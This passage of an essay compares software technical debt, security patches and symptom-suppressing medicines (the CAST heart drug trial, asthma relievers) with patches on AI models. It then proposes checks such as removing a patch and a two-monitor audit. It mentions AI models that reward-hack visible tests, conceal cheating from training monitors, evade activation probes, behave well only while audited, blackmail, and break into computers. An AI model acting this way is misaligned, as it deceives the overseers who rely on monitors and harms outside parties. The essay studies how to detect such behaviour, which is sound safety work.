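The backlog grew a great deal, but so did the programs. Relative to program size, it rose slightly in two of them and fell in the third. Large amounts of debt arrived with releases that added many features, and developers removed a lot of it in occasional clean-ups. These figures cannot show whether an individual repair took longer after being deferred, because SonarQube estimates repair time from the type and extent of a violation, whatever its age.

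Fixing the right technical debt can help a lot. Molnar and Motogna describe a case study of a healthcare communications product, in which researchers compared the six months before and after a major restructuring. The time to resolve an issue improved by 72%, and the team resolved nearly twice as many defects per month. In another study, of five large companies, ignoring debt in a system's basic design led to frequent crises in which work on new features slowed or stopped. Repairing everything was impractical, and the researchers concluded that partial repair offered the best balance.

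### How long shortcuts last

Shortcuts that developers admitted to taking stayed in the code for an average of 18 to 172 days in a study by Maldonado and colleagues, cited in *PromptDebt* (Aljohani and Do, 2025). These averages presumably leave out shortcuts that were never fixed, because a shortcut's lifetime is known only once it has been removed.

According to Maipradit and colleagues, Potdar and Shihab found that developers eventually removed between 26% and 63% of admitted shortcuts, depending on the project. Zampetti and colleagues found that 20% to 50% of removals were accidental, for example when someone deleted a whole section of code that contained the shortcut. If both ranges applied to the same projects, developers would have deliberately repaired between 13% and 50% of the shortcuts they admitted to.

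Even shortcuts meant to be temporary can outlive the reason for them. Maipradit and colleagues searched ten open-source projects for comments marking tasks that had to wait for something else. They found 133, of which 40 were still in the code. In Apache Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, a developer had left a comment about a change to make once a certain issue was closed. The issue had been closed, but nobody had made the change. A line about goblins in a system prompt could just as easily remain after the behaviour it was meant to fix has stopped.

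Developers did not seem to fix the worst problems first, either. In the three programs Molnar and Motogna studied, technical debt lasted a long time regardless of its type or severity.

### Debt in prompts

A system prompt is part of a product's software, so instructions that developers add to it can also become technical debt. Aljohani and Do searched 93,142 Python files collected in January 2024 from public projects that use language models. They found 6,042 comments in which developers admitted to a shortcut, and read a sample of 998. Of these, 66 (6.6%) concerned prompts, such as a reminder to "refine the prompt template".

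Prompts were the largest source of debt specific to language models, ahead of model settings and the frameworks that connect models to other software. But the categories specific to language models together made up only 18% of the sample, so most of the admitted debt was ordinary. The files are also nearly three years old and come from people building on other companies' models, who can't fix the models themselves. A more recent literature review, *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026), also lists prompt debt among the new kinds that language models have introduced.

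These counts include only the problems that developers noticed. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, argues that most prompt debt goes unnoticed, because a team that has never written down what a prompt should achieve can't tell when it stops working. Typical examples of prompt debt are an instruction whose purpose nobody remembers and a prompt that works only with one version of a model. Dingler cites a task on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version. A company that relied on GPT-4 for that task would have needed an earlier measurement to notice the drop.

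Dingler blames the cost of testing. Ordinary software tests cost almost nothing to repeat, but every test of a prompt uses a model that somebody has to pay for. Suppose a customer-service system makes four model calls per request, and its developer tests 500 requests five times each because the answers vary. One round of testing then takes 10,000 calls, and the developer should repeat it after every change to the prompt. Someone adding a single line might therefore try it on only a few examples. The claim that most prompt debt is silent is still only an argument, though, because nobody has counted the silent debt.

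### Correction cascades

Patches can also make later repairs harder. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes the *correction cascade*. Suppose a company has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one. Training a small second model to correct the first model's output is quicker than building a new model. But the correction then depends on the first model's errors, and a third model may depend on the corrected output.

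Suppose a model estimates delivery times and is always 10 minutes too low for rural addresses. A correction adds 10 minutes, so the final estimates are right. Engineers then improve the model so that it is only 2 minutes too low. With the correction still in place, the final estimates are now 8 minutes too high. The improvement has made the product worse, so the company might well reject the new model. Sculley and colleagues called this an improvement deadlock. The engineers have to change the model and all its corrections together, or build the correction into the model, to escape it.

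Something similar could happen with stacked safety measures. Suppose a chatbot scores 10 on a flattery scale, and steering its activations lowers the score by 8. If the next version scores only 3 before steering, the same steering would push it to −5, and it might become needlessly harsh. A developer who tested the new version only with steering applied could conclude that the new training had failed.

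This is a hypothesis, and it should apply to some patches more than others. A filter that blocks dangerous answers has nothing to block once the model stops producing them, so it usually won't make a better model perform worse. A patch that shifts every answer by a fixed amount is more likely to cause problems. So is a probe that reads the model's activations, because training may change what those activations mean.

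The evidence from earlier experiments is mixed. Learned prefixes for toxicity and bias interfered with each other, as the hypothesis would predict. But when Mou and colleagues added three batches of jailbreak training to a model, the later batches were no less effective, and some methods for editing facts worked better after many edits. None of these experiments tested whether old patches made a developer reject a better model.

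Even without a deadlock, layered patches make the source of a problem harder to find. Five patches that can each be on or off give 32 combinations to test. Tukur and colleagues note in their review that much AI debt is latent and spreads through closely connected parts of a system, so the symptom may appear far from its source.

### Security patches that attackers got around

Security offers a more direct test of incomplete fixes, because attackers look for what a patch missed. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, tracks *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix. By mid-June 2022, it had counted 18 for the year. Stone (2022) found that at least nine were variants of previously patched flaws, and four were variants of zero-days from 2021.

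Some of the original patches had treated only the symptom. In Windows and in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, developers had blocked the route used in a demonstration of the attack but left the flaw in place, so attackers reached it by another route. A patch to Apple's iOS checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. Other patches had fixed the flaw, but the fix did not last. A flaw in WebKit, which powers Apple's Safari browser, was fixed in 2013, accidentally reintroduced in 2016 and used in an attack in 2022.

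The share of zero-days that are new forms of patched flaws does not measure how often security patches fail. If software makers had patched 1,000 serious flaws and nine later came back in a new form, fewer than 1% of the patches would have failed, even though those nine made up half the zero-days. The share of zero-days for the whole of 2020 was 25%, as Stone (2022) noted in a separate post about the WebKit flaw, but with so few cases the difference between the years may not mean much. The numbers do show that incomplete patches are valuable to attackers, who can start from a known flaw instead of finding a new one.

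A complete fix also has to reach users. Beer (2022) described flaws in a graphics processor used in many Android phones. The fix was ready, but phones from Google, Samsung and other makers were still vulnerable because they had not received it. An AI company that runs its own models can update them for everyone at once, but distributing a fix is at least as hard for a company that publishes its weights as it was for the phone makers, because it cannot make anyone install the update.

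Stone acknowledged that protecting users quickly can conflict with making sure a fix is complete. She recommended that developers find out how a flaw arose, search for similar flaws elsewhere, and check that the fix covers the cause as well as the case used to demonstrate the flaw.

### AI-written patches

AI agents now write security patches, and researchers can test hundreds of them in the same way. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. They checked each AI-written patch with an input known to trigger the bug, the project's existing tests, and the tests its developers added when they fixed the bug.

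| Model | No longer crashed | Passed existing tests | Passed the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of Opus 4.7's patches that stopped the crash still failed the developers' tests. The gap between stopping the crash and passing the tests is narrowing, and it may be narrower still in newer models.

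A patched program can fail a test even when the bug is gone. In the programming language PHP, a function that creates a range of values crashed when it received certain mixtures of types. One possible patch rejects every mixture. This prevents the crash but also rejects mixtures that PHP is supposed to accept, much as a filter can refuse harmless questions.

More information about the symptom mostly helped the agents remove it. When Le and colleagues showed them the code that triggered each bug in Go programs, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 69% to 95%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 42% to 48%.

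*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents fix the cause of a crash or only the symptom. When a program crashes, it leaves a record of the functions that were running, but the faulty code is often somewhere else. The benchmark uses 213 tasks in which the correct fix lay outside those functions. The three best of 11 agents stopped the original crash more than 97% of the time. Their success rate fell to between 75% and 82% when their patches were tested on several related inputs, and to roughly half when the patched program also had to handle ordinary inputs correctly. These rates are probably lower than they would be for typical bugs because of how the tasks were chosen.

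One of their examples, from an existing benchmark, shows how a patch can turn a visible fault into a hidden one. It concerns mruby, a compact version of the programming language Ruby:

1. A compiler translates the user's program, and a second component, the virtual machine, runs the translation.
2. When a function receives 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in one of its conditions, it sometimes didn't.
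3. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as a list, read memory it should not have read, and crashed.

The human developers corrected the condition in the compiler, while the AI agent added a check to the virtual machine at the point of the crash. The check stopped the reported crash, but a similar operation elsewhere still read the wrong memory. If the first argument was a list, the check passed and the program continued without an error, using the wrong arguments.

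Agents often patched the place where the crash occurred. On that older benchmark, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the crash in 97.3% of 300 tasks. In 92 of the tasks, the developers' fix lay outside the functions involved in the crash, but 64% of the agent's patches for these tasks changed one of those functions. This isn't always a mistake, since a bug can have more than one good fix.

Better diagnosis seems to improve AI-written patches. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes a tool that runs the faulty program to find the functions most likely to contain the cause, then directs the AI to them. Human experts preferred its patches to Codex's by a margin of 20%, although automated tests did not detect the difference.

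### What carries over to AI models

Of the lessons from software, the one about testing applies best to AI models. Checking a repaired chatbot only on the prompts that users complained about is much like checking a software patch with a single crashing input. Anthropic's early training against blackmail had the same weakness, since it did little to improve behaviour in situations unlike the test.

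The evidence about cost is harder to apply to AI models, mainly because software engineers usually know how to repair their own shortcuts. The team that restructured the healthcare product, for example, knew what a better structure would look like. Many faults in AI models have no known reliable repair, so nobody can estimate the cost of fixing them or, from that, the added cost of delay.

Repairs can even get cheaper as researchers learn more. Anthropic's later method for training models not to blackmail worked far better than its first attempt and needed a tenth as much training data. Waiting can therefore save money, but users remain exposed to the fault in the meantime.

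Technical debt also tends to stay harmless in code that nobody needs to change. Safety debt can grow even if the patch stays the same, because the next model is more capable or customers find new uses for the current one. A filter designed for a chatbot may be adequate until the developer connects the model to a company's email. Molnar and Motogna could follow a backlog through 110 versions because the rules stayed the same, whereas the list of necessary AI safety measures changes with almost every model.

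Deferred fixes also harm different people in software than in AI. One definition that Besker and colleagues quote limits the impact of technical debt to "internal system qualities", mainly how easily developers can maintain and extend the software. The developers who lose 23% of their time therefore work for the company that took the shortcut, which gives it a reason to repair the code once its managers notice. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision to defer a fix. Productivity losses in software studies are a very poor guide to how large that harm might be.

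Finally, most technical debt has no adversary. Suppose a patch misses one input in a million. If 100,000 people each use the program once with a random input, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them will hit the gap. An attacker can search for it and then share it with everyone. Attackers do this with security patches too, so those patches are a better comparison for AI safety than messy code is. But the faulty code in mruby did not change in response to the patch. A model that keeps training under a penalty may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, and no study of technical debt has measured anything like that.

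## What medicine shows about treating symptoms

Software researchers mostly compare existing programs, so they can rarely tell how much of the trouble in messy code comes from shortcuts. Medical researchers can test the effect of suppressing a symptom by giving a random half of their patients the treatment and the rest a placebo. In such trials, suppressing a symptom has sometimes killed patients, sometimes hidden a worsening disease, and sometimes just made people more comfortable.

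### The heart drug trial

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra heartbeats, which start in the heart's main pumping chambers and interrupt its normal rhythm. Survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats, and they hoped the drugs would prevent the deaths too.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested this in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, after a successful pilot study, doctors at 27 centres began a full trial in June 1987, planned for 4,400 patients. The patients had survived a heart attack six days to two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, but few or no symptoms from them.

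Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and checked the results with a portable heart monitor. In *Preliminary report* (1989), one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) suppressed the extra beats in 75% of 2,309 patients. Only those patients went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. So, as far as the monitor could show, a drug had already worked in every patient the researchers compared.

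In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide. Of the 730 patients on these drugs, 56 (7.7%) had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). Total mortality was 2.5 times as high on the drugs. In the final analysis, which covered 1,498 patients over an average of ten months, the ratio was 2.4.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
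|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Journal Watch (1991) gives the same totals. They amount to one extra death for about every 21 patients treated.

Doctors had very little warning of the harm, because fainting, heart failure, further heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in the drug and placebo groups. A doctor following a few patients on flecainide would have seen steadier heartbeats and an occasional death, which was already a known risk for heart attack survivors. The harm became clear only when researchers compared the number of deaths on the drug and on placebo in a large group of patients.

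### How the drugs could cause deadly rhythms

Encainide and flecainide block sodium channels in heart muscle. This slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract, which can be dangerous in a damaged heart.

A heart cell that has just fired needs a moment to recover before it can fire again. If a signal travels around a loop of tissue, such as the edge of a scar, it normally returns to cells that have not yet recovered, and dies out. But if it returns after they have recovered, it can set them off again and keep circling, which makes the heart beat dangerously fast. Cardiologists call this *re-entry*. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, explain that it requires a loop longer than the signal's wavelength:

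*λ* = *v* × *r*

Here *v* is the speed of the signal and *r* is the time a cell needs to recover.

Suppose a scar creates a loop of 10 centimetres. With a speed of 50 centimetres a second and a recovery time of 0.25 seconds, the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, so the signal dies out. If a drug slows the signal to 30 centimetres a second, the wavelength shrinks to 7.5 centimetres and the signal can circle. Flecainide also lengthens the recovery time somewhat, but even at 0.3 seconds the wavelength would be only 9 centimetres. (These numbers are invented.)

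The trial's researchers said they did not know what caused the extra deaths, and re-entry is only the leading explanation. Lane and Tinker add that some patients may have developed a poor blood supply to the heart during the trial, or built up high levels of the drug. Re-entry doesn't explain the 17 deaths from other heart problems, most of which followed a new heart attack. Flecainide weakens the heart's contractions, as Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) note in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, so patients on it may have been less able to survive a heart attack.

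Researchers also tested d-sotalol, which lengthens the recovery time and so should have helped if a short wavelength were the whole problem. They stopped this trial early too, because among patients with weak hearts and a past heart attack, 5.0% died on the drug and 3.1% on placebo. Too long a recovery time can set off a different dangerous rhythm, although Lane and Tinker think the evidence that this caused the deaths is open to challenge. Researchers continued to test moricizine, the third drug in the original trial, after 1989. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), they changed the protocol to enrol patients at higher risk of serious rhythm problems. The results were similar to those for the first two drugs.

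### Surrogate endpoints

The extra heartbeats were a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters to the patient. Surrogates give results sooner. A heart monitor can show within days whether a drug suppresses extra beats, but finding out whether these drugs saved lives took more than a thousand patients and most of a year.

A surrogate can predict an outcome well and still be a bad guide to treatment. Let *P* be the number of deaths per 100 patients that the drugs prevented by suppressing extra beats, and *H* the number they caused in other ways. On placebo, 3.5 of every 100 patients died, and on the drugs 8.3 did, so

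3.5 − *P* + *H* = 8.3

which means that *H* = 4.8 + *P*. If the extra beats were harmless, *P* was zero and the drugs caused 4.8 deaths per 100 patients. If suppressing the beats did save lives, the drugs must have caused even more. The trial can't show which is true, so the original idea that extra beats contribute to sudden death might even have been right.

When a developer judges a training penalty by how much cheating a monitor detects, the monitor's count is a surrogate too.

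### Did doctors learn too much from it?

After the trial, doctors avoided flecainide in almost anyone with an abnormal heart structure, including many people who had never had a heart attack. Karakasis and colleagues argue that this caution goes well beyond the evidence. About 79% of the patients on the drugs had entered the trial within 30 days of a heart attack, and only 21% had a heart that pumped out more than half its blood with each beat. About a third had received no treatment to restore the heart's blood supply. Poor blood supply makes heart tissue conduct unevenly, so a drug that slows the signal is especially likely to cause re-entry in that tissue.

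Some later studies support a narrower ban. Burnham and colleagues compared 1,114 patients who took flecainide for a different rhythm problem with similar patients on other rhythm drugs. All of them had stable disease of the heart's arteries. After three years, 9.1% of the flecainide group had died, compared with 19.3% of the others. But doctors chose who received which drug, and they may have kept flecainide for healthier patients. In another large study, patients with obstructed arteries did much worse on drugs of flecainide's type than on sotalol, with a hazard ratio of 3.8. (A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event occurs in two groups, so 2 means roughly twice the risk at any given time.)

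Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, and consider the drug safe for carefully selected patients. Both reviews call for new trials before the guidelines change. That seems right, because the previous argument for giving these drugs to heart patients was also plausible, and it failed when researchers tested it properly.

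### How asthma relievers hide inflammation

In asthma, inflamed airways overreact to triggers such as pollen or cold air. The muscle around the airways tightens, and the patient struggles to breathe. A *reliever* inhaler relaxes this muscle with a drug such as albuterol. A steroid inhaler reduces the inflammation, but patients feel little immediate benefit from it.

Asthma relievers save lives in emergencies, and doctors still use them for that. But relying on them alone is a problem. Marques and Vale (2022) write in *Salbutamol in the Management of Asthma* that quick relief "gives the illusion that asthma is being treated" while the inflammation continues.

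The inflammation can build up for some time before a severe attack. Skolnik, Stieritz and colleagues (2026), in *Beta2-agonist and anti-inflammatory combination therapy for asthma rescue*, describe an analysis of attacks in an earlier trial, which found that patients' breathing typically worsened slowly for five to seven days, then quickly for two or three. Patients used their relievers more as their breathing worsened. A patient who gets relief from each puff during that time may see no reason to call a doctor. Surveys of asthma deaths have often found that the patient delayed seeking help, according to *Beta-agonist overuse and delay in obtaining medical review in high risk asthma*. Some surveys also found heavy reliever use just before death, but they depended on what relatives and friends remembered.

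For decades, guidelines encouraged this reliance by recommending a reliever alone for the mildest asthma. If the disease got worse, doctors asked the patient to take a steroid every day and use the reliever as little as possible. Noorduyn, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *SABA use as an indicator for asthma exacerbation risk*, point out that this is a demanding change for patients who have learned that treatment means fast relief. Many undervalue the steroid and use the reliever more.

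### Is heavy reliever use a cause or a sign?

Several large studies have compared asthma patients by how many reliever canisters they collected in a year. Three or more usually counts as overuse. *Overuse of short-acting β2-agonists in asthma is associated with increased risk* (Nwaru, Ekström et al., 2020) followed 365,324 patients in Sweden for an average of seven years. About 30% overused relievers, and most of them continued to do so. Patients who collected three to five canisters had a 26% higher risk of death than those who collected two or fewer. The risk was 67% higher with six to ten canisters, and more than twice as high with eleven or more. The risk of severe attacks also rose with the number of canisters, but less steeply.

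The obvious objection is that sicker people need more relief. Before the follow-up began, the heaviest Swedish users were already going to hospital for asthma about 18 times as often as the lightest. Researchers try to correct for this by adjusting for age, other illnesses and asthma treatment, which changes the results substantially.

| Study | Patients | Group compared with users of 0–2 canisters | Risk of death before adjustment | After adjustment |
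|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 365,324 | 11 or more canisters | About 6 times | 2.35 times |
| Taiwan | 218,039 | 3 or more | 2.57 times | 1.16 times |
| Hong Kong | 17,782 | 11 or more | 5.69 times | 1.84 times |

The Taiwanese figures come from Wang, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *The prevalence and outcome of short-acting β2-agonists overuse in asthma patients*, and the Hong Kong figures from Fung, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *SABINA + Hong Kong*. In both studies, adjustment removed most of the extra risk, and better data on severity might remove more. Wang and colleagues also matched 24,261 overusers with as many similar patients and found that the overusers' risk of death was still about 17% higher, but they accept that differences in severity probably remain.

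In the 1980s, researchers in New Zealand linked fenoterol, a drug that relieves asthma symptoms, to asthma deaths. Others replied that doctors prescribed it more often to patients with severe asthma, who were already more likely to die. *A Case-control Study of Asthma Death and Life-threatening Attack* describes opinion as still divided, even after many studies had tried to account for severity.

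Randomised trials give some reassurance about the drug itself. Walters, Walters and colleagues reviewed trials that compared using a reliever regularly with using it only when needed (*Inhaled short acting beta2-agonist use in chronic asthma*). Regular users had slightly fewer days with symptoms, and there was no significant difference in major attacks. *Comparison of regularly scheduled with as needed use of albuterol* (1996) reports neither harm nor benefit from regular use in mild asthma. However, Marques and Vale cite evidence that regular use makes the airways less responsive to the drug and can increase inflammation. The trials also can't show what happens to someone who uses a canister a month and never takes a steroid.

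So relievers probably do much less direct harm than the unadjusted figures suggest. But they can still harm patients indirectly if relief leads patients to leave the inflammation untreated. In either case, heavy use is a useful warning. Noorduyn and colleagues studied 115,478 Canadians and found that, after adjustment, severe attacks were about a third more common among overusers. They suggested using canister counts to find patients who need better treatment. Developers could use their patches in a similar way, because a model may be getting worse if its filter has to block more and more answers.

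### Relief and treatment in one inhaler

If patients like their relievers and neglect their steroids, doctors can prescribe a single inhaler that contains both drugs. Each puff then relaxes the airways and delivers a dose of steroid. Patients automatically take more steroid when their symptoms get worse, which is when inflammation is building up.

*As-Needed Albuterol-Budesonide in Mild Asthma* (2025) reports on BATURA, a trial that tested this in 2,516 people whose mild asthma was poorly controlled. When they needed relief, some used albuterol alone and the others used albuterol combined with budesonide, a steroid. During follow-up of up to a year, 9.1% of the albuterol group had a severe attack, compared with 5.1% of the combination group (hazard ratio 0.53). The researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit was so clear. The combination group also needed less steroid treatment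 by tablet or injection, an average of 23 milligrams a year instead of 62.

The trial has some weaknesses. AstraZeneca, which makes the combined inhaler, helped pay for it and wrote the first draft of the paper, according to American Family Physician. The paper also does not break down severe attacks by whether they required a hospital visit or only a few days of steroid tablets. CHEST Physician's *As needed albuterol budesonide found to benefit mild asthma* reports that about 19% of participants were lost to follow-up. But other trials had similar results. Across five trials with 9,657 participants, combined inhalers reduced severe attacks compared with a reliever alone.

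Daily steroids are still better at controlling symptoms. *Reducing Tolerance for SABA and OCS towards the Extreme Ends of Asthma* describes a trial of 3,849 people in which patients who took a steroid every day had good control in 44.4% of weeks, compared with 34.4% for those who used a combined inhaler when needed. Yet in the five trials, the two approaches led to similar rates of severe attacks, and patients with the combined inhaler took less steroid overall. Symptoms were again an imperfect surrogate, because a doctor who looked only at weekly symptoms would have missed that the combined inhaler prevented severe attacks about as well as daily steroids.

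Since 2019, the Global Initiative for Asthma, which publishes widely used guidelines, has advised against treating asthma with a reliever alone.

### Pain and fever

Doctors once worried that painkillers would hide what was wrong with a patient. A person with sudden, severe abdominal pain may have appendicitis or a perforated bowel, and the location of the pain is an important clue. Surgeons therefore often withheld strong painkillers until they had made a diagnosis, even if that meant hours of pain.

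Trials have not borne out the reasonable fear that painkillers would lead doctors to misdiagnose abdominal pain. *Analgesia in patients with acute abdominal pain* (Manterola et al., 2011) reviewed eight randomised trials with 922 patients. Opioid painkillers made patients more comfortable without a detectable increase in wrong diagnoses or wrong treatment decisions. One likely reason is that doctors have clues besides pain, such as blood tests, scans and the patient's account of how the pain began. They can also examine a patient more easily when touching the abdomen is bearable.

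These trials were too small to rule out a modest effect. If 10% of patients are misdiagnosed whether or not they get painkillers, chance alone could make the two groups differ by about four percentage points in a sample of 922, so a real increase of two points could easily go unnoticed. Painkillers may carry this risk, but the relief they give is certain and immediate.

Fever is harder to judge, because it may help the body fight an infection but puts strain on a very ill patient. In *Acetaminophen for Fever in Critically Ill Patients with Suspected Infection*, Young, Saxena and colleagues (2015) gave 700 intensive-care patients either acetaminophen (paracetamol) or a placebo every six hours. After 90 days, 15.9% of the acetaminophen group and 16.6% of the placebo group had died. The typical patient spent 23 of the first 28 days alive and out of intensive care with acetaminophen and 22 with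 the placebo, a difference that could be due to chance.

Treating the fever therefore seems to have made little difference to how patients fared, although the trial could not rule out a fairly large increase or decrease in deaths. The patients were also receiving drugs for their infections, so the result does not show what happens when a fever is lowered at home before anyone has looked for its cause.

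### When suppressing a symptom is safe

Suppressing a symptom is easiest to justify when the symptom itself hurts the patient, nobody needs it for a diagnosis, the treatment doesn't worsen the underlying condition, and somebody is also treating the cause.

| Treatment | Is the symptom itself harmful? | Does anyone need it as a signal? | Does the treatment worsen the condition? | Is the cause treated too? | Result |
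|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide after a heart attack | Unclear, and most patients barely noticed it | Not for diagnosing the heart attack | Yes | No | More deaths |
| Reliever alone | Yes | Yes, it warns of rising inflammation | Disputed | No | Quick relief, but more severe attacks than with a combined inhaler |
| Combined inhaler | Yes | Less, since each puff also treats the inflammation | No sign of it | Yes | Quick relief and fewer severe attacks |
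| Early painkillers for abdominal pain | Yes | Partly, but doctors have other clues | No sign of it | Once doctors find it | Less pain, with no clear rise in errors |
| Acetaminophen for fever in intensive care | Possibly | Less, since doctors already suspect an infection | No sign of it | Yes | No clear benefit or harm |

The effect on the underlying condition matters most, because a treatment that makes the disease deadlier is a bad one even if it does well by every other measure. This effect is also the hardest to check in advance. Flecainide, for example, looked beneficial before researchers counted deaths and found that the drug had increased them.

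Patches on AI models differ in similar ways. A filter that blocks instructions for making a chemical weapon suppresses something harmful in itself and doesn't change the model's weights. A penalty for mentioning cheating in written reasoning is much harder to defend. The mention harms nobody, it may be the only sign that the model is cheating, and penalising it doesn't remove the cause of the cheating. A developer who uses such a penalty should have another way to detect cheating, much as a surgeon has scans.

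OpenAI's response to the July 2026 break-in was closer to the combined inhaler, since the company both isolated its models and changed its graders.

### Where the analogy fails

A drug that raised deaths 2.5 times in one group of heart patients shows that a treatment can suppress a warning sign while increasing the danger. It is not evidence that a training penalty will make an AI model more dangerous. None of the medical numbers apply to AI, and researchers have to test for this effect separately in each case.

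The mechanisms also differ. Flecainide harmed patients through a side effect on the heart's electrical signals. A training penalty can reward a model for hiding the penalised behaviour, but nothing rewards a heart for hiding an irregular beat. Asthma is a closer parallel because patients who overuse their reliever inhalers tend to under-report it, though they are hiding the overuse rather than the disease.

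The outcome that matters is also harder to count in AI than in medicine. Nearly 1,500 heart patients were enough to reveal the drugs' harm because deaths were fairly common, at 3.5% on placebo and 8.3% on the drugs. If a model did something catastrophic once in a million tasks and a patch doubled that rate, a developer would need to observe many millions of tasks to notice. So developers will often have to rely on surrogates such as test scores, and will have fewer chances than doctors to check them against the real outcome.

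Doctors could combine a reliever with a steroid because they already knew that steroids reduce inflammation. For some faults in AI models, nobody has found a comparable treatment for the cause, so a developer who wants to treat both symptom and cause may only be able to apply a patch and fund the search for a root-cause fix.

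## How to check a patch and reward a root-cause fix

A developer who patches a model while looking for the cause needs a way to tell when the problem is gone. Complaints and detections also fall when a model gets better at hiding what it does, so a drop in either doesn't prove that the model is fixed. The developer can learn more by testing the model without the patch, testing it in other settings, and checking it with a monitor that wasn't used in training.

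### Removing the patch

The simplest check is to run the same prompts with and without the patch. If a chatbot flatters users in 2% of test conversations with an instruction against flattery and in 30% without it, the instruction is still suppressing the behaviour. If the rate is 2% either way, the developer can delete the instruction.

Small tests can miss rare failures. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. So 300 clean conversations rule out a failure rate above about 1%, which may be enough for flattery but provides very little evidence about rare disasters. A developer who switches off a filter to run this check has to isolate the model first.

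This works for instructions, filters, steering vectors and edits to a model whose original weights were saved. It doesn't work for a training penalty, because the penalty's effects are spread through the weights. The developer could continue training without the penalty and see whether the behaviour returns, but the new training might teach the behaviour again.

### New settings

A fix that removes the cause should also work in new settings, such as a longer task or another language. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell which change made the fix fail.

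A setting is new only the first time a developer tests fixes in it. If a developer tries 20 useless fixes and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Hochberg therefore recommends a fresh evaluation after the developer has used test results to choose a patch.

### The two-monitor test

For penalties, Hochberg proposes comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one that the developer has used neither for training nor for choosing between versions of the model. The independent monitor should be better at catching concealed cheating. If both monitors are equally good at catching open cheating and neither flags honest work, the expected difference between the shares of tasks they flag is

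gap = (*d*′ − *d*) × *κ*

Here *d*′ and *d* are the probabilities that the independent monitor and the training monitor detect concealed cheating, and *κ* is the share of tasks on which it occurs.

Suppose the independent monitor catches 80% of concealed cheating, the training monitor catches 30%, and the model cheats covertly on 10% of tasks. The gap between their flag rates is (0.8 − 0.3) × 0.1 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. In 1,000 tasks, the independent monitor would flag 80 and the training monitor 30. If the penalty had removed the cheating, neither would flag anything.

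To check that a gap is not just chance, Hochberg looks at the tasks that only one monitor flagged. In the example, if the monitors' mistakes are unrelated, the independent monitor alone would flag about 56 tasks and the training monitor alone about 6. Without concealed cheating, such disagreements should split roughly evenly. His formula for the size of the audit gives these figures for an 80% chance of noticing the problem:

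| Situation | Expected gap | Tasks to audit |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5 points | About 150 |
| The model also cheats openly on 10% of tasks, and each monitor catches 90% of that | 5 points | About 200 |
| The independent monitor catches only 40% of concealed cheating | 1 point | About 2,850 |
| Concealed cheating occurs on 1% of tasks | 0.5 points | About 1,500 |
| Concealed cheating occurs on one task in a million | Almost nothing | About 15 million |

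The test is practical for common cheating but close to hopeless for very rare misbehaviour. It also has to be repeated, because concealed cheating may take time to spread after the penalty begins.

Comparing the monitors separately on different groups of tasks can help to find the cause. Hochberg's payoff model predicts concealment on tasks that the agent doubts it can solve. If the monitors disagree only on those tasks, the developer has good reason to check whether the tasks are broken.

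### When the test fails

If the independent monitor wrongly flags 6% of honest work and the training monitor wrongly flags 1%, their flag rates will differ by 5 percentage points even when the model never cheats. The developer therefore has to measure both error rates on tasks where it is already known whether the model cheated.

Monitors can also miss the same cheating. In one experiment that Hochberg cites, models trained to evade one activation probe also evaded some probes that were never used in training. An independent monitor should therefore examine different evidence from the training monitor. If the training monitor reads the model's reasoning, the independent one might run the model's code against hidden tests. Adding more monitors of the same kind does little. If half of concealed cheating leaves no trace they can detect, even a hundred of them will miss that half.

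A model that recognises the audit can behave well until the audit ends. The developer can also spoil the test by using the independent monitor to decide which version to release. Meta privately tested 27 model variants on a public ranking site before it released Llama 4. If a developer chose among that many variants by how rarely a monitor flagged them, it might pick the one best at evading that monitor.

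Even a genuine gap doesn't show that the penalty caused the concealment, since models sometimes conceal things without any monitor to avoid.

### What 266 training runs showed

Hochberg also reanalysed published results from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, to write code. Each model was rewarded for passing one visible test, and the other tests were hidden. A model that wrote code to satisfy only the visible test would do well on that test and badly on the others. For example, if it passed the visible test 95% of the time and all the tests 20% of the time, the gap would be 75 percentage points.

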